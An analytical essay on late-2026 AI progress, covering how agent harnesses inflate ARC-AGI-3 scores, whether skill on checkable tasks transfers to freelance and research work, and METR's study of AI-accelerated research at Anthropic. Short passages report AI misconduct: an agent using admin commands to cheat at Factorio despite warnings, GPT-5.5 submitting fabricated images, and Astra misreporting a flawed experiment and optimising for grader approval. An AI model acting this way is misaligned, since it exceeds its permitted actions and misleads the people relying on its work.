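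The two halves also depend on each other. Reinforcement learning works only when a model sometimes succeeds, so a better base model can learn from harder tasks and may gain more from the same training. That may be why the same drop in loss doesn't always produce the same gain in capability. OpenAI's loss fell several times faster in 2026, but METR didn't find a comparable acceleration in the Epoch index, according to 机器之心. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

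Even if pretraining stopped improving now, superintelligence might not be delayed by much. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for reinforcement learning and other later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The SAR could then probably build smarter systems without lower pretraining loss. If they are right, pretraining loss is a poor guide to how soon superintelligence will arrive, because the remaining progress could come from parts of training that it doesn't measure.

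## How much of the gain comes from the software around the model

A model's score can change a great deal even when its weights stay the same. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play the same puzzle games in two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the other, which also cost less to run. A month earlier, Nvidia had reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in Nvidia's own harness, compared with an official score of about 30%. Some apparent progress in models may therefore be progress in the software around them or in how people test them.

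### What a harness does in one run

Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, includes a simple harness that its developers adapted to these games. With it, Opus 5 scored 99.95%, according to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. The harness repeats a short loop:

1. It converts the screen to text, saves it in a file and adds it to a log of the whole game.
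2. It calls the model with instructions and a set of tools for searching files and running programs.
3. The model looks through the log, tests its ideas with small programs and writes its next moves in a file.
4. If the model service is too busy to answer, the harness tries again. If the model finishes without writing any moves, the harness asks for them.
5. The harness checks that the moves are valid, plays them and records what happened.

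The log is the agent's memory, because the harness starts a fresh conversation on each pass. Other harnesses keep one long conversation and, when it gets too long, either delete the oldest part or have the model summarise it (called compaction).

In a game, the next screen shows whether a move worked, but other kinds of work need a separate check. Prime Intellect's *Prime Agent* describes a harness that can run software tests before it lets an agent finish and send any errors back for another attempt. Nvidia's harness, AVO, includes a supervisor that checks whether an agent is repeating itself without making progress and, if so, redirects it.

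### What ARC-AGI-3 asks

These scores come from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. A player sees a 64 × 64 grid of colours and a few possible actions, such as moving in a direction or clicking a square. Nobody explains what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a game in which clicking a tile changes its colour, and small patterns indicate which neighbouring tiles must match. Later levels add controls that change several tiles at once.

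A model scores higher when it uses fewer actions. If a typical person clears a level in *b* actions and the model takes *a*, it gets 100 × (*b*/*a*)² points, up to a cap. With a human baseline of 20 actions, a model that takes 25 gets 64 points, one that takes 40 gets 25, and one that takes more than 100 gets none. Later levels also count for more. In a six-level game, the sixth level has six times the weight of the first, so a model that clears only the first three can score at most 29%. A harness that loses information late in a game therefore greatly lowers a model's score.

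ARC Prize has published 25 of the games and keeps 110 hidden. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the hidden games are significantly harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes that ARC Prize doesn't regard scores on the public games as a valid measure of progress, because developers can tune their systems to those games.

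### What changed between the set-ups

The two Astra runs are the cleaner comparison, since ARC Prize ran both on the same hidden games. Its standard harness sends the model a record of earlier screens and visible replies, and invites it to write notes for itself. The harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move and deletes the oldest turns when the record gets too long. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning and summarises old turns, but adds no hints about the games.

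ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the standard run cost $26,098 and the run with the adapter cost $17,332, both at the maximum reasoning setting. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

The adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and OpenAI uses the same features in its own products. The adapter was not built around the games, but OpenAI had investigated these features because an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on this benchmark. It described the results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

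Nvidia's result mixes several changes. Nvidia built AVO to speed up programs that run on graphics chips, then connected it to the games through an interface based partly on VISTA, a harness designed for ARC-AGI-3. AVO keeps a lasting memory of earlier attempts and uses a supervisor. The 30.2% baseline, from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), used a different reasoning setting, and Nvidia ran AVO only on the public games. The choice of games also affects scores. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard but 13.3% on the public games. Nvidia warns against treating the difference between 30% and 100% as AVO's contribution.

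But the result doesn't seem to depend on anything special about AVO. Prime Intellect reached 95.5% with Opus 5 in a general coding harness after changing only the task prompt, and the Strands harness scored even higher.

### Whether the harness adds ability or stops hiding it

OpenAI argues that the standard harness understated what its models could do. Sol had to work out each game again on every move, because it had access to its earlier moves but not the plans behind them. A person would also struggle if they forgot their reasoning after each move and had only brief notes to go on.

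In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) tested how much this kind of forgetting matters. In a set of artificial tasks, a small OpenAI model saw a fact and needed it many steps later. The model succeeded every time when it had the full history, and also when the harness had deleted the fact but the model could look it up again. When the fact was deleted and the model could not look it up, it succeeded in 7.5% of cases, about what guessing would achieve.

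Lencevicius then changed the ARC-AGI-3 harness one part at a time, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The average score rose from 9% to 63% when the harness used summaries instead of deletion. It fell to 36% without the invitation to take notes, then rose to 72% when the harness also kept the model's private reasoning. These figures are rough, because Lencevicius counted only one run of each set-up per game. On one game, two runs of the same set-up scored 58% and 18%.

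Astra's results also suggest that summaries matter a lot. With reasoning turned off, it scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. There was presumably little private reasoning to keep, so most of the gap probably came from how the adapter handles old turns.

A harness can also give a model tools it lacks by itself, such as a way to run code. In another harness, ARC Prize saw Astra write a program to solve mazes, then others to handle combat and predict where guards would move. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the people it tested had no code or scratch pad.

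If a good harness could supply most of the ability these games require, it should bring weaker models close to stronger ones. Prime Intellect ran its harness with several models, and Agentpedia reports the scores from Prime Intellect's chart. The table combines those scores with the results above and with results from Tycho, a harness that people developed specifically for ARC-AGI-3. In Tycho, the model writes a program that simulates each game.

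| Model | Standard harness | With reasoning kept and old turns summarised | Prime Agent | Tycho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%* | 98.6%* | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2%* | – | 95.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | 78.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | 25.7% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | – | – | 8.6% | – |

\* Official leaderboard score. The other scores are for the public games, and reasoning settings vary.

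Astra needed only a better memory of its own work to reach a near-perfect score, which strongly supports OpenAI's reading for that model. For Sol, the same kind of change recovered 25 points, and the remaining 62 came from harnesses that offered much more than that. Some of what they added was inference compute, since Tycho called Sol about 1,060 times per game. Terra and GLM-5.2 remained far behind in a harness that worked very well for Opus 5. The chart doesn't show how much they gained from the harness, but it clearly didn't make up for their weaknesses.

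Lehmann and Vahdati found the same limit when they swapped harnesses between models. Success required both a capable model and a harness that let it work. Harnesses written by Sol did not help Terra or a smaller model, Luna, and those written by Claude Sonnet 5 scored close to zero even when Sol was playing.

Osmani claims in *Agent Harness Engineering* that a decent model in a great harness beats a great model in a bad one. That can be true when the models are fairly close. Sol completed the public games in the Tycho harness, while Astra scored 62.7% on the harder hidden games in the standard harness. The claim is less plausible for a model as far behind as Terra.

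### Models that write their own harnesses

Much of this engineering may soon need fewer people. Lehmann and Vahdati gave models a nearly empty software project and had each write a complete harness for playing ARC-AGI-3. They tested nine combinations of model and reasoning setting, with three independent attempts at each. In each attempt, the model played five games through its harness, studied the records and revised the code twice. They then scored every version on twenty other public games.

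The first versions scored from 0% to 97%, averaging 24.5%. Two revisions raised the average by 8.4 points on the five practice games but only 2.8 points on the others, which could be chance. One harness written by Sol improved from 29% to 54% after a revision changed its memory and its limits on decisions. Another fell from 44% to 22% across two revisions. The first replaced a continuing conversation with a short notebook, though other parts changed too.

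The models could have kept the old version but never did. Choosing whichever version scored best on the practice games would have raised the average gain to 4.5 points. Other systems include this kind of selection. *Self-Harness* (2026) accepts a change only if it passes a test, and reports improvements for all nine pairs of model and benchmark it tried. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports a rise from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work at a computer's command line, without changing the model.

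Models are still less reliable at building harnesses than people who guide the design. At the same reasoning setting, harnesses written by Opus 5 averaged 40% after two revisions, while Tycho scored 100% on the same twenty games. Astra's own harnesses scored 93% to 98%, so the gap may be closing.

Harnesses that improve themselves can also get better at cheating. Prime Intellect had its agent play the factory-building game Factorio and save useful tactics as it went. The agent discovered that it could use administrator commands to put resources directly into its machines, and did so despite reminders not to cheat. The process that had been saving legitimate tactics then began refining ways to cheat.

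### Whether better models need simpler harnesses

Astra scored 99.9%, its best result with the adapter, without an elaborate design. Prime Intellect argues that many harnesses now hold models back because developers designed them around the weaknesses of earlier models. A fixed sequence of steps might once have kept a model on task, but it may prevent a better model from finding a quicker way to do the work.

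*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on programming tests, depending on the harness (the software around the model). With later Claude and Gemini models, a full-featured harness beat a minimal one by only 2 to 4 points. The older range covers more harnesses, including some poor ones, so the two gaps aren't fully comparable. Within one harness, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%.

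A harness may get simpler because a company has trained the model to do what the software used to do. *Prime Agent* (2026), the technical paper on Prime Intellect's harness, reports that many of the harness's features go underused because no model has been trained with them, and predicts that future gains will come from developing models and harnesses together. According to NeuronFeed, the researcher Lilian Weng thinks models may absorb many harness improvements, but that people will still need to specify goals and context.

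### What this means for forecasts

After Astra's release, the most widely shared comparison was between its score of 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had repeated the comparison, later pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Mixing harnesses in this way could distort a forecast. By Epoch AI's formula, on a benchmark with the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, the gap between 62.7% and 98.6% is worth about 18 points of capability, or roughly 15 months of progress at the recent pace. The real index combines dozens of benchmarks, so one such mistake would affect it much less.

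If the old harness was hiding ability, models were already better at unfamiliar games than their scores suggested. That is a reason to think AI is further along, but not to expect the same jump again, because the gain from no longer discarding a model's reasoning comes only once. If harnesses add ability, they are a separate source of progress that needs no new training run. That progress could be fast if models learn to design harnesses reliably, but it could come one kind of work at a time if each kind needs its own harness.

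The models themselves improved under either reading. In the standard harness, scores rose from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for Sol, 30.2% for Opus 5 and 62.7% for Astra. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize credits Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact, so some of its gain may come from better note-taking, but that skill would help with other long tasks too.

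ARC Prize now plans to publish scores from both harnesses. The standard harness's scores are better for estimating how fast models are improving, while the adapter's are closer to what models can do in practice. Even the higher score covers only games with fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. TNW reports that Astra initially scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index, the same as the model it replaced.

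## Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over to other work

A computer can check a mathematical proof completely. It can check a diagnosis if somebody supplies the right answer, but it can't reliably determine whether a client would accept a set of architectural drawings. If skill at checkable tasks carries over, models that get better at proofs should also get better at diagnoses and drawings. Otherwise, they should improve less on tasks that are harder to check, except where companies have trained them on similar work.

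### What AI proved in 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives almost *n* pairs, and a large square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2*n*. If neighbouring points in the grid are a fifth of a unit apart instead, each point well inside it has 12 others exactly one unit away, because a point 3 steps across and 4 up is as far away as a point 5 steps along a row. That gives almost 6*n* pairs. Other spacings raise the number further, but very slowly, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

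In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with far more pairs. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). Kucharski's *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who said he would have recommended the paper to one of the field's leading journals "without any hesitation".

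The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in a similar way. It concerned functions, built from polynomials, that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. If a certain determinant calculated from the function has the same nonzero value everywhere, different inputs that are very close together always give different outputs. The conjecture was that this holds for all different inputs, however far apart. By July 2026, a counterexample from Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false for lists of three or more numbers. A mathematician can check such a counterexample just by calculating the determinant and finding two inputs with the same output. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that Fable's counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

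OpenAI's model solved a Millennium Prize problem by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, are "fatally flawed", in the words of Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Mathematicians had been exchanging rumours about where the proof came from, and OpenAI denied all the allegations.

Two proofs from November 2026 had to rule out every exception to a general claim, whereas refuting such a claim takes only one. The first, VP ≠ VNP, compares two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, each calculation has about 2.4 quintillion terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps, but nobody had found one for the permanent.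 According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that no comparable shortcut exists. The proofs cover every possible method that uses additions and multiplications.

The second was the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard formula's estimate. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion, and the formula overestimates the count by 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the error there is below about 1.1 million, and gives a similar limit for every larger number.

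Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November after working on it with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting long ago. In one argument, Stepanov builds a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution of an equation. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so if each solution counts as ten zeros, there can be at most 100 solutions. Counting repeated zeros requires something like differentiation, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.

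Alpöge had the two of them combine two ideas from a toy problem, and found the setting where similar ideas might work for the primes. They imitated repeated zeros with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge made some of the most important choices, and Claude supplied much of the mathematics that made them work.

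The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers certified it within about a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers found the proof valid. Nobody had to understand the argument to do this. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop", passed 250,000 pages.

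Sceptics could reasonably ask whether earlier results came from famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that this objection no longer holds, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035.

A proof checker can grade an attempt at any formal statement, so developers could train models on an enormous number of similar tasks. They couldn't train on the answers to these problems because nobody had solved them. The results are therefore excellent evidence that models can go far beyond their examples within mathematics, but weak evidence about anything else. Even Yudkowsky expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test", which excludes much other work.

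### Ord on asking the right questions

Alpöge and Claude worked on a question that Riemann had asked in 1859. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), Ord argues that finding such questions is a separate skill from answering them, and that there is very little evidence that AI has it. The proofs since then don't count against his main point, because people had posed those problems too.

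Good mathematical questions are hard to find by search because there are far too many possible questions. Suppose a line in a journal holds 60 symbols from an alphabet of 50. That allows about 10^102 different lines. Even if only one in a trillion made sense, a machine that settled one every microsecond would still be working when the stars burned out. A machine that could instantly judge how interesting each statement was would still have too many to go through. Mathematicians somehow find good questions while considering only a tiny fraction of the bad ones.

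Ord also argues from information content that finding the question can be half the work or more. If a theorem takes 500 bits to write down, the question of whether it is true already contains 499 of them, and the answer adds one. Counting bits is a good way to see how much a question contains, but it doesn't measure effort, since the one-bit answer to Riemann's question took 167 years.

Inventing a new field is even harder. Before the seventeenth century, nobody could state a precise question about expected values because probability theory didn't exist. Ord thinks someone could have explained the key ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, but nobody thought of them for another two thousand years.

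Nobody has a good benchmark for asking questions, so companies lack both good training data and an automatic way to score it. Models may still have picked up the skill from reading mathematics or learning to prove things, and Ord claims only that there is little evidence either way. In a talk covered by the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao similarly divided problem solving into stages and described AI as pretty good at one of them, providing and verifying a proof.

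Patel thinks AI research depends less than mathematics does on asking deep questions, but accepts that AI has progressed most in the easily verified parts of mathematics, such as finding counterexamples. Patel wrote this a week before the Riemann proof. Neither that proof nor VP ≠ VNP is a counterexample, so models can already do more than Patel's concession suggests.

A proof as long as Alpöge's requires coming up with many intermediate claims, which is a modest form of asking good questions. Each claim can be scored by whether it helps complete the proof, but the choice of which problem to work on can't be scored that way.

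### Diagnosing patients from simulated cases

Diagnosis requires judgement about incomplete and misleading facts, but researchers can score it when they already know what was wrong with the patient. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported how its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians did on simulated cases in which they asked questions and ordered tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, and the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

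*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a paper on an earlier version, explains the method. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary of the case. A separate model holds the rest of the file and releases findings only on request. In MAI-DxO, a language model plays a panel of physicians who list possible illnesses and choose tests that are worth their cost. In the earlier version, the AI scored 80% and the physicians, who couldn't look anything up, averaged 20%. The physicians scored higher in 2026, perhaps largely because they could use reference materials.

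The emergency cases are probably a better guide to ordinary medicine than the journal cases, since journals choose cases that would puzzle a generalist. The AI's lead was smaller on the emergency cases but still large. Neither test required the AI to examine a patient or notice that one was hiding something.

Developers could easily have trained the models on similar tasks. Medical journals have published thousands of cases with their diagnoses, and a company can turn each one into an exercise with an answer key. The pretraining data also included a great deal of medical text. The study shows that AI's strengths extend well beyond formal proofs, but not that training on proofs contributed to those strengths.

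### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work that has no answer key. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects, worth about $144,000 in total, that 358 freelancers had done. The projects include architectural designs, animations, audio editing and web applications. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese account of the July results. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the score, called the automation rate, as the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

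The scores up to July in this table come from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, and the November scores come from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2.

| Agent or model | When | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | Before July 2026 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
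| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Some of the rise came from changes to the harness. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that acted as a demanding client, checking the files against the brief and sending the work back until it passed or the budget ran out. The budget for each project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable 5's tokens cost more. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects, but 新智元 reports that it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest.

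These changes can't account for most of the progress. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also had the demanding client in July, and four months later Fable 5.2 scored about five times as high as Opus 4.8 had. With that score, it would satisfy a client on about 99 of the 240 projects, compared with six for the best agent of October 2025. This is the best evidence that recent gains extend beyond work that a program can grade.

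It is much less clear that these gains came from skill on checkable tasks carrying over. A company could train for this work directly by hiring freelancers to produce thousands of practice projects and paying people to grade some of the results. Parts of many projects are also checkable, such as whether a web application runs.

The results also complicate forecasts based on time horizons. In programming, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI, but according to 新智元, that pattern did not hold on the Remote Labor Index. A model might manage a long data analysis and fail at a short animation, so the length of task it can handle in one field may be a poor guide to what it can handle in another.

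### What automatic graders miss

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tested whether AI judges could replace it. It calibrated the judges on work by older models, then had them score newer ones. The judges ranked the models roughly correctly but overstated their scores. They gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the 6.3% it got from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times its 8.3%.

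Judging this work is hard because a judge has to open each file in the right program, use it and think like a paying client. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fabricated images of its model, and a judge could tell only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. But the demanding client in the harness is also an AI judge, and the Center for AI Safety credits it with improving the work. Even an unreliable judge can catch a missing file or an ignored instruction.

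The same gap appears in software, even though it is one of the easiest kinds of work to test. METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use, because of problems such as poor documentation and missing tests. The SWE-bench comparison that Reed cites involved other models and tasks, but also showed that automatic scores overstate how much work is finished.

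Training on automatic scores can widen the gap between skill on checkable tasks and skill on other work. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this may be happening with GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is a reviewer's impression, supported by mostly negative user feedback, and no test has established the cause.

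### Well-defined and open-ended work at one employer

The Remote Labor Index covers many trades, so a model's failures could come from weak drawing skills as easily as from poor judgement. Epoch AI's tests of its own work vary less, since the same organisation sets every task and applies the standards it uses for its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks requiring judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

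In a pilot experiment, Astra tested several models but set their token limits so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The code worked, so no error message would have revealed the mistake, but an experienced researcher would have been suspicious of the result. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style.

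A score of 65% overstates how close a model is to automating a task. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one independently 65% of the time, it would meet all ten on only about 1.3% of attempts. Real requirements aren't independent, but Hong and colleagues say that a person who submitted any of this work would have had to revise it. However, a test understates progress if it removes tasks once models master them. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

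Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models still fell short in November. Developers could have trained them on coding and data analysis in general, but hardly on one small organisation's taste in charts. One would expect this pattern if skills carry over only partly.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an AI safety paper, comes closest to testing the skill Ord says is missing. It measures whether models can tell which of two research proposals is better. A poor choice of project can waste months, and no program can grade the choice.

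Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that people had written for a research programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred what question each proposal might have been answering, then wrote new proposals in response to those questions and some others. Four experienced researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers were strongly confident in and pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

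Even experts found this difficult. Their estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions. It rose to 68% with discussion and strong confidence, and to 77% when the test was restricted to large differences in score. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

The best model, Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of pairs. Guessing would average 50%, but with only 92 pairs a guesser would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so it isn't certain that even Fable 5 did better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the strongest models at general agentic work, scored close to 50%. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

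These results aren't enough to rank the models, but they make it unlikely that the models have caught up with people. In mathematics, by contrast, scores rose enormously over the same months. If skill at proofs carried over strongly to research judgement, models related to one that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis should do much better than a coin toss here.

There are reasons to expect some improvement, however. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it, a tendency that may be fixable. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that neither the experts nor Fable had a fair chance to think. By the reader's estimate, the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable used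 few tokens and couldn't search the web.

The experts could also be wrong. The benchmark measures agreement with their preferences, and nobody carried out the projects to see which ones succeeded. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. This seems unlikely to explain scores near 50%, because such a model should still agree with the experts on the clearest cases, and the benchmark uses the pairs they found clearest.

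Companies probably had little data for training models to judge research proposals. They have plenty of published papers, but few records of experts comparing proposals before anyone did the work. They could pay for more of these records, as they did with other specialised data. If scores then rose on TASTE but not on judging proposals in a field such as chemistry, that would suggest research judgement also has to be taught one field at a time.

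### Training on one field and testing on another

None of these comparisons isolates transfer. Experiments with open models can, since researchers can control the training and test everything else.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 open reasoning models. Most of those that had improved at mathematics did not improve correspondingly in other fields. Because the models had different training histories, the researchers then trained copies of a single 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics. Copies trained with reinforcement learning also got better in other areas, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost existing abilities.

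*SWE-RL* (2025) reported a similar result for software. A model trained with reinforcement learning on changes to real programs also improved at five other kinds of task, including mathematics and general language understanding. A version trained by imitation got worse at them on average.

Transfer also depends on the field being tested. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained and tested models on six kinds of problem. Practice in other fields readily improved the models' performance in mathematics, programming and science. Their performance on logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables improved meaningfully only when they practised on those problems directly. Cheng and colleagues link this difference to pretraining, which includes much more text about the first three fields than about the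 other three.

This fits the idea that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks mostly teaches a model to make better use of the knowledge it already has. That could explain why models do so well at diagnosis, which has an enormous literature. If the idea is right, this training would help little with knowledge that people rarely write down, such as why an experienced researcher distrusts a particular proposal.

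All three experiments used open models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and larger models may transfer skills more widely. The experiments also measured transfer with tests that a computer could grade, so they show that practice in one checkable field can help in another, but not whether it helps with work that only people can judge. A leading company could find out by training one copy of a base model on mathematics and code alone and another on both plus professional work, then having people judge the two copies on the same freelance projects. If the first copy did nearly as well as the second, most of the rise on the Remote Labor Index could have happened without any practice at freelance work.

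## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

If skill at checkable work is enough to bring superintelligence soon, AI companies should be among the first to notice, because their own research would speed up. The most detailed outside evidence of such a speedup comes from METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic. But other tests from the same year show that AI still does badly at carrying out a whole research project by itself.

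### What METR found at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free tokens but no payment. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and relied on the company's records of them.

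Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at clearly defined tasks at about double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them.

The main evidence METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI also covers models that Anthropic has not released. For these, METR used the date when most Anthropic employees got access.

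| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Brinsa (2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*) explains that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. Recent models that solve the hardest tasks have improved a lot if those tasks are much harder than the rest, but less if they are only slightly harder. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the index alone can't rule out a very small acceleration.

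METR gives two possible reasons why the rate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the Anthropic-only figure the better guide. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025.

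The unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, which doesn't fit the view that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. Someone looking only at public models could still argue for that view.

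METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20. AI would then account for 8 of the 10 extra points, and without it the models would gain about 12. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. But it thinks other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

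The AI was mostly helping people do research. METR reports that the AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers had seen early signs that it might soon do so.

### What outsiders can't check

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and said it removed this evidence because the information could help other developers go faster.

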